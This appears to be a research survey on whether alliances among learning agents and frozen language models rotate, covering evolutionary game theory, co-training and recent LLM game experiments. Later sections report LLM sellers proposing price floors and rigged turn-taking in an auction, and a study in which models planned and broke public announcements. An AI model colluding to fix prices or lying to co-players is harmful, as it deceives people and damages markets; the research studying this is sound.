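García and van Veelen (2018), in *No Strategy Can Win in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, argue that such cycles are unavoidable if games are long enough and the set of possible strategies is unlimited. From any equilibrium, a harmless variant can spread by chance and allow a strategy to invade that could not have done so alone. More sophisticated strategies don't prevent this. They also point out that the length of a simulation affects what researchers see. One early study saw cooperation emerge but stopped after at most 1,000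 generations, too soon to check whether it would collapse. Another ran for up to 90,000 generations and found cycles.

The order of events can be less regular. In *Chaos and the evolution of cooperation* (Nowak and Sigmund, 1993), players remembered only the previous round, and cooperation could rise and fall periodically or chaotically. In *Adaptive Dynamics of Extortion and Compliance*, Hilbe, Nowak and Traulsen (2013) found a cycle in which large populations moved from selfish strategies through extortion to compliant ones. An extortionate player makes sure it never earns less than its opponent.

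These are all two-player games, so they explain how cooperation between partners might decay but not why a particular outsider would replace one of them. *The rise and fall of cooperation through reputation and group polarization* is a little closer to alliances, because its agents use reputation to decide whom to help. One type of agent gradually takes over and polarises the population into groups, after which defectors can invade and cooperation collapses. This again is not a rotation of partners.

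Something similar could happen to a neural network in co-training. If all its partners cooperate, it earns the same reward whether or not it would retaliate against a defector. Training then does nothing to preserve its ability to retaliate, and random changes to its weights might gradually weaken it. The evolutionary models don't test this, but some of Baker's agents ended up cooperating with a partner that always defected, which is the condition that lets defectors return.

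### Keeping old opponents in training

Population-based training is a common remedy for learning cycles. Here the term means drawing each learner's opponents from a pool of agents, often including saved copies from earlier in training. The aim is to keep a learner from forgetting how to deal with earlier opponents as it improves against the current one.

Matching Pennies shows how this could work. Over each cycle, the second player chooses heads half the time on average. A first player that trained only against the current version would keep chasing it. If it trained instead against an even sample of all past versions, it would face heads and tails equally often and have no reason to favor either. Mertikopoulos and colleagues note that in zero-sum games, the average policy approaches equilibrium while the players keep cycling.

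Training against old opponents can preserve a learner's ability to retaliate in the prisoner's dilemma. With the payoffs above, tit-for-tat loses 2 points to a defector, while an unconditional cooperator loses 20. If 10% of a learner's games were against defectors, tit-for-tat would earn an average of 1.8 points more per game than unconditional cooperation, which would no longer spread by chance. This may be why old versions mattered so much for reciprocity in Baker's experiments, although those versions were not all defectors.

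The majority game has an empty core, meaning that some pair can always do better than under the current division of the unit, and training against varied opponents doesn't change this. Training might produce a very stable policy of always bidding for the poorer ally. Three agents with that policy and large enough bids would rotate through the pairs within every game, while their weights hardly changed. Opponent pools are therefore a better remedy for cycles across training than for cycles within a game.

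### What experiments with learners recorded

The contract experiments in Gifting come closest to showing rotation. When all three learners could sign binding contracts, rewards became "more chaotic", which Hughes and colleagues attribute to competition for contracts. The number of contracts rose during training while discards fell, so the learners were still exchanging chips.

These results don't clearly show that the pairs rotated. Hughes and colleagues plotted rewards, discards and the number of contracts, but not who had signed with whom. Each learner's reward would also rise and fall if one pair replaced another at random. Random replacement is quite plausible in Gifting, because an outsider can match the half of the prize a player already expects but can't offer a larger share of a two-way draw. Small changes in the learners' policies could therefore decide who pairs with whom. Averaging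 over several training runs could also hide a rotation if different runs reached the same stage at different times. To settle the question, researchers would need to list the pairs at successive points within a single run and check their order.

Average rewards can't replace such a list. *Developing, Evaluating and Scaling Learning Agents in Multi-Agent Environments* (2022), an overview of research at DeepMind, reports that reinforcement learners could negotiate coalitions and share the gains roughly in line with a power index, which measures how often a player turns a losing coalition into a winning one by joining it. In the three-player majority game, the index gives each player 1/3. But players would average 1/3 whether they divided the unit equally every time, rotated through the pairs, or formed pairs at random.

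Studies that let learners choose their partners found that behaviour eventually settled. In *Partner Selection for the Emergence of Cooperation in Multi-Agent Systems* (2019), agents playing the prisoner's dilemma went through phases dominated by different strategies. These phases resemble part of the evolutionary cycle, but they led to mostly cooperative play after about 15,000 episodes instead of starting over. *Coevolutionary networks of reinforcement-learning agents* (Kianercy and Galstyan, 2013) analysed learners that adjusted both their actions and their ties to other players, including groups of three. Without exploration, the stable networks were built from stars, in which one player is the hub for others. Above a certain rate of exploration, a network with everyone equally connected became stable. Partner choice alone therefore doesn't make alliances rotate, though these learners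 weren't competing to divide a fixed prize.

An experimenter can also force partners to change. *Hidden Coalitions in Multi-Agent AI* (2026) trained 12 agents in three groups of four, with two pairs inside each group, and linked their rewards to match this structure. Partway through one 25,000-episode experiment, it suddenly changed the reward structure, so the agents had to learn to coordinate with new partners. This is a useful test of whether a method can detect a change of coalition, but the agents did not cause the change.

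Agents that have learned to take turns can go on doing so with their weights fixed, so a regular change of winner or partner doesn't necessarily mean that the agents are still learning. *Loss aversion fosters coordination among independent reinforcement learners* (2019) trained agents with Q-learning until they took turns. In the simpler version of the game, ordinary learners managed this reliably only if they gave future rewards almost full weight, learned slowly enough and played more than 100,000 episodes, while people needed around 25. Making the learners more sensitive to losses sped up the process.

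## How much do frozen language models change their play during a game?

Frozen language models often change their play when a co-player behaves differently, and the stronger ones can learn a simple opponent's patterns within a single game. They respond much less reliably to changes in the payoffs, and much of their play comes from tendencies they already have in the first round. Nearly all the evidence comes from two-player games or groups with a shared goal, so it doesn't show whether these models can keep an ally against a rival.

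### What stays fixed and what changes

When a player has to move, let h stand for everything in its context window: the rules, any instructions and the record of earlier rounds. A frozen model chooses action a with probability

π(a | h, θ),

where θ stands for its weights and π for its policy. The record in h grows each round, while θ stays the same. A co-trained agent chooses actions in the same way, but after a batch of games the training algorithm also changes the weights:

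new θ = old θ + α × g.

Here g is the direction in which the algorithm estimates that reward will rise, and α is the size of the step.

Frozen weights don't rule out learning during a game. For example, a program can recalculate the average payoff of each of its actions before every move and usually pick the action with the highest average. Its choices improve as the record grows, even though its code never changes. A language model might do something similar when it reads a game's history.

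A frozen model keeps what it learns this way only while the record stays in its context. If an experimenter clears the context, the model returns to the action probabilities it had before the first round and treats a former ally like a new player. A co-trained agent may also start its next game with an empty record, but its weights still carry the effects of earlier games, so it may open differently than it did earlier in training.

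Many experiments with language models last only about ten rounds, so a model has little time to find out what kind of partner it has. An unconditional cooperator, a tit-for-tat player and a grim-trigger player all behave alike until somebody defects. Suppose that, under the payoffs Baker used, a model defects in round 1 as a test and cooperates in round 2 to see the reaction. If the partner doesn't retaliate, the model defects from then on. If the partner does retaliate, the model offers to cooperate again and gives up after one more refusal. Over ten rounds it earns 38 points from an unconditional cooperator, 18 from tit-for-tat and 0 from grim trigger, which never cooperates again after the first defection. Steady cooperation would have earned 20 from each. A frozen model gets one such trial per partner, while co-training can average the results of many trials over millions of episodes.

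In the first round there is no record of earlier play, so the opening move depends only on the weights and the instructions, and it varies widely between models. In *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, Affonso (2026) tested 25 models on 38 games. In ten-round cooperation games, Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 cooperated in 99% to 100% of first rounds, while GPT-5 Nano stayed below 2.7% in every round. The result of a short game between two such models may reflect their earlier training more than anything they learn from each other.

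### An endless cycle between two fixed players

Two tit-for-tat players start by cooperating. Suppose that player A defects by mistake in round 3:

| Round | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | cooperates | cooperates | defects (slip) | cooperates | defects | cooperates |
| B | cooperates | cooperates | cooperates | defects | cooperates | defects |

In round 4, B copies A's defection while A copies B's cooperation. In round 5 they swap, and they keep swapping each round until one of them slips again. With Baker's payoffs, each alternates between earning 4 and −2, an average of 1 per round instead of 2. If the player due to defect cooperates by mistake, both cooperate again. If the player due to cooperate defects, both defect until there is another slip.

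Neither player has learned anything, since each follows the same rule in round 100 as in round 1. Any two players must eventually cycle if they see only the last k rounds and always respond the same way to the same record. With two actions each, only 4ᵏ records are possible, so one must eventually recur, and everything that followed it then recurs too. Players who see only the last round must fall into a cycle of at most four rounds, counting steady play as a cycle of one. The argument fails if the players choose at random or know the round number, but it explains why cycling in actions doesn't prove learning.

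Clearing the record separates the two explanations, because tit-for-tat players would go back to cooperating, while agents whose weights had come to favour taking turns could start alternating straight away.

Researchers can also replace one player with a scripted partner. Because they know the partner's rule, they can calculate the best response and check whether the model moves towards it. Or they can alter the history, for example by replacing past defections with cooperation while keeping the rules and the length of the record the same. If a frozen model's action probabilities then change consistently, the change must come from the record. The corresponding test for co-trained agents is to show the same record to copies saved at different stages of training.

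In an early test, Akata and colleagues had GPT-4 play Battle of the Sexes, a game in which two players do best by choosing the same option but each prefers a different one. People often solve it by taking turns. GPT-4 failed to coordinate with a scripted partner that alternated between the options, even though it could predict the partner's moves. It coordinated better when the researchers asked it for a prediction before each choice, although this gave it no new information. The same failure could hurt allies in Odd One Out, who also do best by taking turns.

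### The collective-risk game

The largest test of this kind with scripted partners, *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (Huynh, Pham and colleagues, 2026), gives mixed results. It covers 3,950 games with five models: Grok 4.20, Qwen3-235B, GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite and Claude Haiku 4.5. In each game, six players start with 40 units each. In each of ten rounds, every player privately puts 0, 2 or 4 units into a shared pool, and everyone then sees what each player gave. If the pool reaches 120 units, the players keep what they have left. If it falls short, a catastrophe destroys all their remaining units with probability p.

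An equal split costs each player 20, or 2 per round, and leaves 20 for certain. If nobody contributes, each player keeps 40 with probability 1 − p, for an average of 40(1 − p). These are equal at p = 1/2, so a group that wants the highest average payoff should contribute nothing below that risk and exactly 120 above it. At a risk of 20%, for instance, contributing nothing is worth 32. Individual incentives are less clear. One player can't reach the target alone, so contributing nothing is an equilibrium at every risk below 100%.

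In self-play, six copies of one model played together at 11 levels of risk from 0 to 1. Four of the five models contributed about the equal share at every positive risk, and their average changed by at most 0.2 units around the halfway point. Human groups in the original version of this experiment reached the target in half of their games at 90% risk and in none at 10%. The models' results across all risk levels were:

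| Model | Units per player at zero risk | Games reaching the target | Average expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20.9 | 98% | 18.9 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 20.0 | 100% | 20.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.0 | 70% | 19.2 |
| Qwen3-235B | 18.0 | 2% | 10.9 |
| Grok 4.20 | 37.4 | 100% | 5.0 |

The best possible average is 25.5. A player that strongly disliked risk might reasonably pay 20 units to avoid even a 10% chance of losing everything, so flat contributions at positive risks are not necessarily a mistake. Contributing at zero risk, however, costs the player money and helps nobody, and only GPT-5.6 Luna stopped doing it.

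The groups also failed in different ways. Grok 4.20 kept paying into a pool that was already full. Qwen3-235B usually paid 2 in each of the first nine rounds and nothing in the last, so its groups missed a target they would have reached by repeating their previous moves. It skipped the last payment about as often when the group needed the money as when it didn't, so it was probably responding to the round number rather than the amount in the pool.

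The wording of the instructions explains part of this. The basic prompt never stated the player's goal, and it said the group "must" reach the target. Removing the hints about an equal split did not lower any model's contributions, and neutral wording made little difference at zero risk. When Huynh and colleagues added a sentence saying that only the player's own cash mattered, zero-risk contributions fell to 0.3 units for Claude Haiku 4.5, 1.4 for Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite and 4.8 for Qwen3-235B. Grok 4.20 still contributed 36.7 units.

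Even with the stated goal, most models did not respond to the size of the risk. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite still contributed about 20 units at both 10% and 90% risk. GPT-5.6 Luna was again the exception, contributing 7.7 units at the low risk and 20.1 at the high one. Under the basic prompt, which did not state the goal, Luna and two other models were asked separately which plan would pay more. They mostly answered correctly and changed their answer as the risk changed, but their contributions in games with that prompt stayed almost the same. Unlike a reinforcement learner, whose reward builds the goal into every update, a frozen model has to take its goal from the text.

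### How the models responded to scripted partners

Huynh and colleagues placed each model with five scripted partners, who always paid 0, always paid 2, always paid 4, or copied the group's average. The model didn't know that its partners were scripted. The researchers found the best response by checking all 59,049 possible sequences of ten moves. If the partners always pay 0, the group can't reach the target, and if they always pay 4, it reaches the target without the model's help, so the best response in both cases is to pay nothing. If the partners always pay 2, the best response is to pay nothing when the risk is below one half and a total of 20 when it is above. Partners who copy the group's average always pay 2 under these rules, so the best response to them is the same.

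The models played only 186 of the 1,000 games exactly optimally. The experiment was designed so that the equal share, the models' usual contribution, was an optimal choice in 300 games. The models played optimally in 62% of those games and in none of the other 700.

This count is harsh, because paying nothing from the first round requires a player to know its partners' rule before seeing them move. A better measure is what a model pays once further contributions can no longer affect the outcome, which happens after about six rounds with the partners in this table:

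| Model | Partners always pay 4: before / after the outcome is settled | Partners always pay 0: before / after the outcome is settled |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 4.5 / 0.0 | 8.5 / 0.0 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 10.9 / 0.0 | 13.6 / 0.2 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 14.2 / 1.1 | 7.7 / 0.1 |
| Qwen3-235B | 12.3 / 8.1 | 17.8 / 12.1 |
| Grok 4.20 | 16.7 / 16.2 | 19.6 / 11.1 |

Three models almost completely stopped paying, while Qwen3-235B and Grok 4.20 kept paying. The prompt did not show the running total, so arithmetic errors might explain some payments into a full pool.

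Across games with the three types of partner that contributed a fixed amount, partner type explained 69% to 92% of the variation in contributions for every model except Grok 4.20. Risk, alone or in combination with partner type, explained at most 5%, compared with about half for a player that always chose the best response. The models' contributions clearly depended on the record of play.

A simple rule could produce much of this effect. A player that contributes 2 units per round until the outcome is settled would contribute a total of 12 units with partners who never contribute, 20 with partners who contribute 2 per round and 12 with partners who contribute 4, whatever the risk. Partner type would then explain all the variation in the player's contributions, even if it chose them without predicting what its partners would do. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite came close to this pattern. GPT-5.6 Luna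 gives better evidence of adaptation because it contributed only 4.5 units with generous partners, and stopping that early meant relying on them to keep contributing.

Partners also mattered when different models played together. GPT-5.6 Luna contributed only 10.5 units alongside five copies of Grok 4.20. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite kept to its usual 2 units even when the group had no margin for error. Six copies of Gemini succeeded in every game, but when Qwen3-235B, which tended to skip the last round, replaced one of them, the group succeeded in only 11 of 30 games.

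These results cover one game in English and one model from each of five providers. Several of the models are small or fast, and the versions of Qwen3-235B and Grok 4.20 did not use extended reasoning, so larger reasoning models might do better. Each condition had only ten games, and the researchers tested only one version of the stated goal, and only in self-play. The players also shared an interest in avoiding the catastrophe, so none of them could gain by forming an alliance against another.

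### Asking a model for its whole strategy

A game shows how a model responds to one history, but an experimenter can also ask how it would respond to others. In *Strategies of cooperation and defection in five large language models*, Pal, Mallela and colleagues (2026) asked five models what they would do in the first round of a prisoner's dilemma and after each of the four possible outcomes of the previous round. They asked each question 50 times and labelled the moves L and R to avoid familiar language.

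All five models always cooperated after mutual cooperation, so in an error-free game they would look nearly identical. Their responses to other outcomes differed widely. Claude Sonnet 4 defected only after it had cooperated while its partner defected. GPT-4o defected after anything except mutual cooperation. Llama 3.3 70B forgave a partner's defection in 13 of 50 trials. Gemini 2.5 Pro played roughly "win-stay, lose-shift", which repeats a move that earned a high payoff and switches after a low one. GPT-5 fell between this rule and Claude's.

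These answers make it possible to calculate what two copies of each model would do if one defected once by mistake and each saw only the previous round:

| Model | After one mistaken defection |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | The copies take turns defecting forever |
| GPT-4o | Both defect forever |
| GPT-5 | Cooperation returns after about 3 rounds on average |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Cooperation returns after about 4 rounds on average |
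| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Cooperation returns after about 9 or 10 rounds on average |

(The figure for GPT-5 assumes that it always defects after being exploited and always cooperates after mutual defection, as it would under both of the rules it resembles.) Claude's rule would thus lead to the same endless alternation as tit-for-tat, without any change in its policy. Its rule also depends on how many past rounds the prompt shows. When the prompt showed two, Claude defected even after mutual cooperation if its partner had exploited it in the round before that.

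Pal and colleagues then changed the conditions of the game. Cooperation should become less attractive as the game becomes more likely to end after each round. As this probability rose from 1% to 50%, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 cooperated less, while Claude's play did not change. Llama gave the same answers at every probability, but simply mentioning a stopping probability had changed its rule from forgiving to unforgiving. Raising the temptation to defect had a clearer effect, and GPT-5 came close to always defecting when the temptation was very high. Changing the instructions had an even stronger effect. When told to exploit the other player as much as possible, all five models defected almost all the time.

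The researchers also had the models play each other for exactly ten rounds, with the full record in the prompt. GPT-5 defected only in the last round, and every other model cooperated throughout. The other models could easily have gained by defecting in the last round too, since nobody can retaliate after it.

Asking about every possible history is practical only if the histories are short. A ten-round game between two players with two actions each has 349,525 possible histories before the last move, counting all lengths. With three players, the number rises to more than 153 million. In *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory*, Huynh, Dao-Sy and colleagues (2025) instead trained a classifier on simulated games between players with known strategies, including tit-for-tat and win-stay, lose-shift, and used it to label ten-round games played by language models. They found that the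 language of the prompt, English or Vietnamese, sometimes affected behaviour as much as the choice of model. Using a classifier requires far fewer questions, but it can't distinguish strategies that differ only in how they respond to events that never happened in the game.

### Differences between model generations

A new generation of a model has new weights, so it may respond differently to the same record. Affonso found that the cooperation rate among OpenAI's small models fell from 50.3% for GPT-4o Mini to 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano, while Google's Flash models rose from 8.3% for Gemini 2.0 Flash to 56.8% for Gemini 3 Flash. The provider explained more of the variation in cooperation than model size, generation or reasoning ability.

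The models in these comparisons differ in both generation and size. The larger GPT-5.4 cooperated 48.4% of the time, so not all of OpenAI's newer models showed the decline. Overall cooperation rates also combine how a model tends to open with how it reacts to its opponents' moves.

Round-by-round results show more clearly how a model uses the record and the number of rounds. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated in 86.9% of first rounds and more than 54% of ninth rounds, but in none of the tenth. Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 still cooperated in about 56% to 57% of last rounds. Affonso suggests that the Claude models may value cooperation for its own sake, but allows that they may just not reason backwards from the end. A fixed policy that takes account of the round number could explain Gemini's sudden switch, even if Gemini learned nothing from its opponent.

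Gemini's play also differed between generations. Gemini 2.5 Pro cooperated in the last round of the ten-round games that Pal and colleagues ran, which Gemini 3 Pro never did in Affonso's tests. The two experiments used different opponents and prompts, so this isn't a controlled comparison, but the difference is a reason to be careful about applying results from one version of a model to the next.

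### Learning an opponent's habits

The strongest evidence of real adaptation comes from rock-paper-scissors. Choosing at random is safe, but a player can win consistently only by finding a pattern in the opponent's moves. *Discovering Differences in Strategic Behavior between Humans and LLMs* (Wang, Kasenberg and colleagues, 2026) compared four models with 411 people who had faced the same 15 scripted bots. The models played 20 games of 300 rounds against each bot. Some bots followed a simple rule 90% of the time, such as playing whatever would beat the opponent's last move. Others tracked the opponent's habits and played to exploit them.

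Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5.1 won more often than people did against the simpler bots. The models also approached the best possible win rate sooner, although people eventually reached a similar level. The models improved within a single game, with fixed weights, and favouring one move could not have produced these gains against so many different bots. GPT-OSS 120B, a smaller open model, won less often as the game went on. Wang and colleagues suspect that it couldn't make good use of a long record of play.

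Even the stronger models could not beat the most complex of the rule-following bots, and the models generally won less often against bots that adapted to them. To understand how the players differed, Wang and colleagues searched for short computer programs that predicted each player's choices. The programs that best matched people and GPT-OSS 120B tracked how often the opponent played each move, while those for the stronger models also tracked which moves tended to follow others. None of the programs accounted for the possibility that the opponent was modelling the player in return. The programs are only descriptions that fit the data, but a player who overlooks that possibility might struggle to foresee an ally's betrayal, since allies adapt to each other.

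Newer models seem much better at this task. Wang and colleagues contrast their results with a 2024 study of ten-round games, in which GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 did no better than chance and GPT-4 did worse than people. Some of the difference may come from Wang and colleagues' use of longer games, because ten rounds contain few repetitions of any pattern.

Some evidence from the prisoner's dilemma indicates that models also act on what they infer. In *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games* (2026), models played 30 rounds against five types of scripted opponent and could see the ten most recent rounds. Models defected much more often once their written reasoning had settled on the opponent's true type. This order suggests that they identified the opponent and then used that information, though a model's written reasoning may not accurately describe how it reached its choice.

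Theory gives reasons to expect such learning to go further in long games. *Reasonably reasoning AI agents can avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably* (2026) proves that agents with fixed weights can come close to an equilibrium if they correctly revise their beliefs about the others as the record grows and learn to choose nearly the best response to those beliefs. The result applies to infinitely repeated games, so it doesn't guarantee that agents will be close to an equilibrium by round 10, and the equilibrium they approach may be permanent defection.

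### Longer records and more reasoning

Models can cooperate less when they see more of a game's past rounds. *The Memory Curse* tested seven models on four games of up to 500 rounds, with nine record lengths ranging from no past rounds to the last 80. Longer records reduced cooperation in 18 of the 28 combinations of model and game. In the prisoner's dilemma, GPT-OSS-20B cooperated 92.1% of the time when it saw two past rounds and 20.6% when it saw 80. But five of the seven models always cooperated in that game at both lengths.

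In the Trust Game, the researchers then kept the record at 80 rounds but replaced the oldest 78 with invented mutual cooperation. Cooperation recovered substantially in all five models tested, so the decline in cooperation was caused mostly by the record's content, not its length. They also paired two players with the same weights, one shown two rounds of history and the other 80. The player with the longer record cooperated less, by 28 percentage points for Llama 4 Scout. A frozen model can therefore move from cooperation to a lasting breakdown because old defections remain in its context, and it may resume cooperating sooner if they drop out.

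Asking models to reason before they answered often made the decline worse. In the game where reasoning hurt it most, Llama 3.3 70B, with 80 rounds in view, cooperated in every round when it gave only its choice, but 6.9% of the time when it reasoned first. *Beyond Successful Play* (2026) tested models in a hide-and-seek game against a scripted opponent that anticipates how the other player learns. Neither larger models nor more reasoning effort consistently improved adaptation to this opponent. The largest Qwen2.5 model tested, with 72 billion parameters, scored −13.0 as seeker and −16.1 as hider, compared with −4.9 and −11.1 for the 3-billion-parameter version.

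The same paper applied an altered-history test to a trained model that kept written beliefs about its opponent. Shuffling these beliefs changed some of the model's actions but did not clearly make its predictions worse, which suggests that it wasn't using the beliefs as evidence about what the opponent would do.

Changing the weights can have a much larger effect than anything in the record. *The Memory Curse* fine-tuned a small model, Mistral-7B, on selected text rather than by co-training. The text consisted of examples of reasoning about long-term benefits in a public goods game. With 80 rounds in view, the model's cooperation rose from 50.3% to 99.9% in that game and from 34.8% to 100% in the Trust Game, which was not part of the training. The researchers chose the examples for their style of reasoning, but 98% of them ended in cooperation, so the model may partly have learned just to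 cooperate. It also played only copies of itself, so the results don't show whether it would still retaliate against a defector.

*Grounding Natural Language for Multi-agent Decision-Making with Multi-agentic LLMs* (2025) comes closer to comparing the two kinds of adaptation. It tested a pre-trained model that could retrieve past interactions, with and without fine-tuning, in a repeated prisoner's dilemma with incomplete information. The players' strategies drifted only slightly towards equilibrium without fine-tuning but moved much closer with it. This suggests that access to memories can't fully replace weight updates, at least for that model. The game had only two players, however, so neither version could abandon one partner for another.

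## Do frozen language models form, keep and betray alliances?

In games with three or more players, a language model can drop one partner for another, which the two-player games ruled out. Frozen models propose alliances in such games, sometimes before anything has happened that could have prompted them to. They also break promises, often after planning to. It is much less clear whether their alliances rotate, because few experiments record who supports whom in each round.

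Some popular games can't show whether models form alliances, because the rules assign the allies. In Secret Mafia, one of the games in *MINDGAMES* (2026), the opening message tells each mafia player who its teammates are. Games that leave at least part of the choice of allies to the players provide better evidence.

### Sellers who fix prices

An informal forum post, *An inquiry into emergent collusion in Large Language Models*, describes an auction in which language models play three buyers and three sellers for eight rounds. Each seller names an asking price and each buyer names a bid, without seeing the others' current offers. A matched buyer and seller trade at the midpoint of their offers, so if a buyer bids 93, a seller who asks 50 gets 71.50 and one who asks 70 gets 81.50. A high ask raises the price but risks losing the buyer to a cheaper rival. The sellers therefore do best if they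 all ask for more, but each is tempted to undercut the others.

The instructions told each model to maximise its total profit. The models could send private messages or stay silent, and nothing in the prompt suggested coordinating. But the prompt described the model as purely an "execution algorithm" and assigned risk checks to another system, which may have made the models less cautious about breaking the law.

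Models from several developers used the messages to propose minimum prices. OpenAI's o3 read the logs and scored them from 0 to 10 for illegal conduct. The share of games scoring at least 7 was 75% for Grok 4, 71% for DeepSeek R1, 39% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 23% for GPT-4o and 19% for Grok 3 Beta. These scores are a loose measure of collusion, because o3 was also one of the models tested and many of the quoted messages are proposals that end with a request for the others to agree. A high score doesn't show that the others complied or that profits rose.

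The timing of the messages is more informative. Some models proposed a price floor in the first round, before any trade, so the idea must have come from their weights and instructions. Later messages did use results from earlier rounds. For example, a Claude Sonnet 4 seller noted that prices had risen from 66 to 83 and urged the others to keep asking 85.

Some sellers also took turns winning. In one game, GPT-4o proposed asking 70 while its partner asked 71, so that GPT-4o would win the round. It proposed that they swap prices in the next round. Partners in Odd One Out need this kind of arrangement. Alliances aren't cycling here, because the partners stay the same even as the winner changes from round to round.

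The communication rules also affected who allied with whom. When players in the same role could not message each other, some sellers made deals with buyers instead. Claude Opus 4 repeatedly agreed with a buyer on an ask of 40 and a bid of 64, which let them trade at 52. In another game, o3 organised a price floor with the other sellers while making side deals with buyers. The post gives examples but doesn't report how many agreements the sellers broke or how long the others lasted.

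An earlier paper, *Shall We Team Up*, also concluded that competing language models can find ways to cooperate without being explicitly told to.

### Groups that settle and partners who leave

An alliance lasts only if its members would rather stay than leave. *Coalition Formation in LLM Agent Networks* tested this with six agents, two running GPT-4, two running Claude 3 Opus and two running Llama 3 70B, all in versions from 2024. The agents began each episode divided into groups. In every round, each agent considered whether it would prefer a different group, and one agent could move. The episode ended when no agent wanted to move or after 30 rounds. The researchers called a division stable if every agent preferred to stay in its group. They ran 400 episodes for each method of choosing groups.

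When the prompt only asked for a preference, 41.8% of episodes ended in stable groups, compared with 28.3% for groups formed at random. Asking the models to reason step by step raised this to 58.4%, and a longer prompt that told them to compare the members' skills and the costs of coordinating raised it to 73.2%. With the longer prompt, the models also answered repeated questions more consistently, which probably explains much of the improvement.

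One episode did cycle, with an agent repeatedly joining and leaving the same group. When the researchers repeated the question, they found that the agent's preferences were inconsistent. This differs from the cycle in the majority game, where an outsider breaks up each pair by making a better offer. The paper also describes a cycle that can continue indefinitely even if both agents have fixed preferences. A weak agent gains by joining a strong one, the strong agent leaves because it prefers to be alone, and the weak one follows.

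The stability figures show whether the models' preferences settled, but not whether the models chose well. In the paper, a group's value is based on the best skills among its members, minus a coordination cost that rises with size, and the members split it equally. Every agent in the experiment therefore earns at least 0.51 alone, at most 0.20 in a pair, and less in larger groups, so any agent that understood its payoff would leave its group. In an episode the paper presents as a success, one agent gave up about 0.57 alone to join a group of three, where its share was about 0.04. The groups also don't compete, because each agent's payoff depends only on its own group.

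In *Super-additive Cooperation in Language Model Agents* (Tonini and Galke, 2025), six copies of one model played the prisoner's dilemma in pairs, and either player could end a match early and move on to another opponent. Each player had too few rounds in the tournament to play every match to its full length. The prompt listed payoffs of 1 point for a round of mutual defection and 3 for a round of mutual cooperation, so leaving a defector could save rounds for a better partner.

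The researchers ran three versions with small open models. In one, each model tried to maximise its own score. In another, they divided the six players into two teams of three, and players faced only the opposing team and tried to maximise their team's score. The third combined both goals, with matches within and between teams. The models cooperated at these rates:

| Model | Individual goal | Team goal | Both goals |
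|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 14B | 22% | 23% | 32% |
| Phi-4 Reasoning | 21% | 13% | 43% |
| Cogito 14B | 50% | 59% | 55% |

For Qwen3 and Phi-4, the higher cooperation in the combined version came mainly from matches between teammates. The prompt named the teams and told each player to value its team's score, so these alliances weren't emergent. The comparison with the team-only version is also unfair, because teammates never played each other in that version.

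Players in Tonini and Galke's tournament could end a partnership. Tonini and Galke report how often the models cooperated, but not how often they left or what a partner had done just before, so we can't tell whether players left in response to defection. Leaving also differs somewhat from abandoning an ally for a rival, because a player who leaves goes on to the next opponent in the tournament.

### Planned betrayal and changes of mind

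A player who breaks a promise may have meant to break it all along, or may have changed its mind after making it. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Lie*, separated these cases by dividing each round into three stages:

1. Each agent privately writes down the action it intends to take and what it will tell the others.
2. The agents announce their actions in turn, and each sees the announcements made before its own.
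3. After seeing all the announcements, each agent privately chooses its real action.

Suppose an agent announces that it will order a cheap meal and then orders an expensive one. If its private plan already named the expensive meal, the betrayal was planned. If the plan named the cheap meal, the agent changed its mind. An agent can also plan to order the expensive meal, announce the cheap one, and then order the cheap one, keeping its word despite having planned to lie.

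After each round, the agents saw everyone's announcements, actions and payoffs. Each then gave every other agent a trust score from 1 to 5 and wrote a short comment. Only these scores and comments carried over into the next round's planning.

Five agents played each of six games for 10 rounds:

- **Diner's Dilemma:** The players split the bill equally. An expensive meal brings 10 units of enjoyment and costs 8, while a cheap one brings 5 and costs 2. Everyone earns 3 if all order cheap and 2 if all order expensive, but each player gains 3.8 by switching to the expensive meal.
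- **El Farol Bar:** Going to the bar earns 10 if at most two players go and loses 5 if more do. Staying home earns 0.
- **Volunteer's Dilemma:** A volunteer earns 0. The others earn 1 each if somebody volunteers and lose 5 each if nobody does.
- **Tragedy of the Commons:** Each player catches up to five fish, but everyone gets nothing if the total exceeds 15.
- **Public Goods:** Each player puts up to five tokens into a pool, which grows by half and is then split equally.
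- **Weakest Link:** Effort is costly, and the reward depends on the lowest effort in the group.

Shi and colleagues tested GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Llama 4 Maverick, in groups of identical copies and in mixed groups. They ran each combination of game and group 20 times, for about 126,000 decisions in total. The table gives the share of announcements that identical copies broke, with the share of those breaks that were planned in brackets:

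| Game | GPT-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Llama 4 Maverick |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diner's Dilemma | 97% (100%) | 27% (98%) | 98% (100%) |
| El Farol Bar | 49% (32%) | 37% (74%) | 99% (100%) |
| Volunteer's Dilemma | 29% (4%) | 62% (44%) | 66% (87%) |
| Tragedy of the Commons | 74% (54%) | 54% (89%) | 10% (28%) |
| Public Goods | 26% (92%) | 20% (92%) | 88% (95%) |
| Weakest Link | 15% (76%) | 0% | 25% (75%) |

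When models broke an announcement, they had usually planned to, but no model was consistently honest or dishonest. The clearest case of a model changing its mind is GPT-5.2 in the Volunteer's Dilemma. An agent probably offers to volunteer, sees that another has offered too, and decides it is no longer needed. GPT-5.2 broke 10% of its announcements in the first round and about a third from the fourth round on, so it may have learned to rely on the others.

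The design may have increased the number of planned betrayals. In the planning prompt, the agent had to state separately what it would do and what it would announce, which hints that the two could differ. The final-stage prompt also repeated the agent's private plan, so an agent may have followed the plan partly because it was in view. Shi and colleagues also caution that the written plan might not reflect how the model reached its decision.

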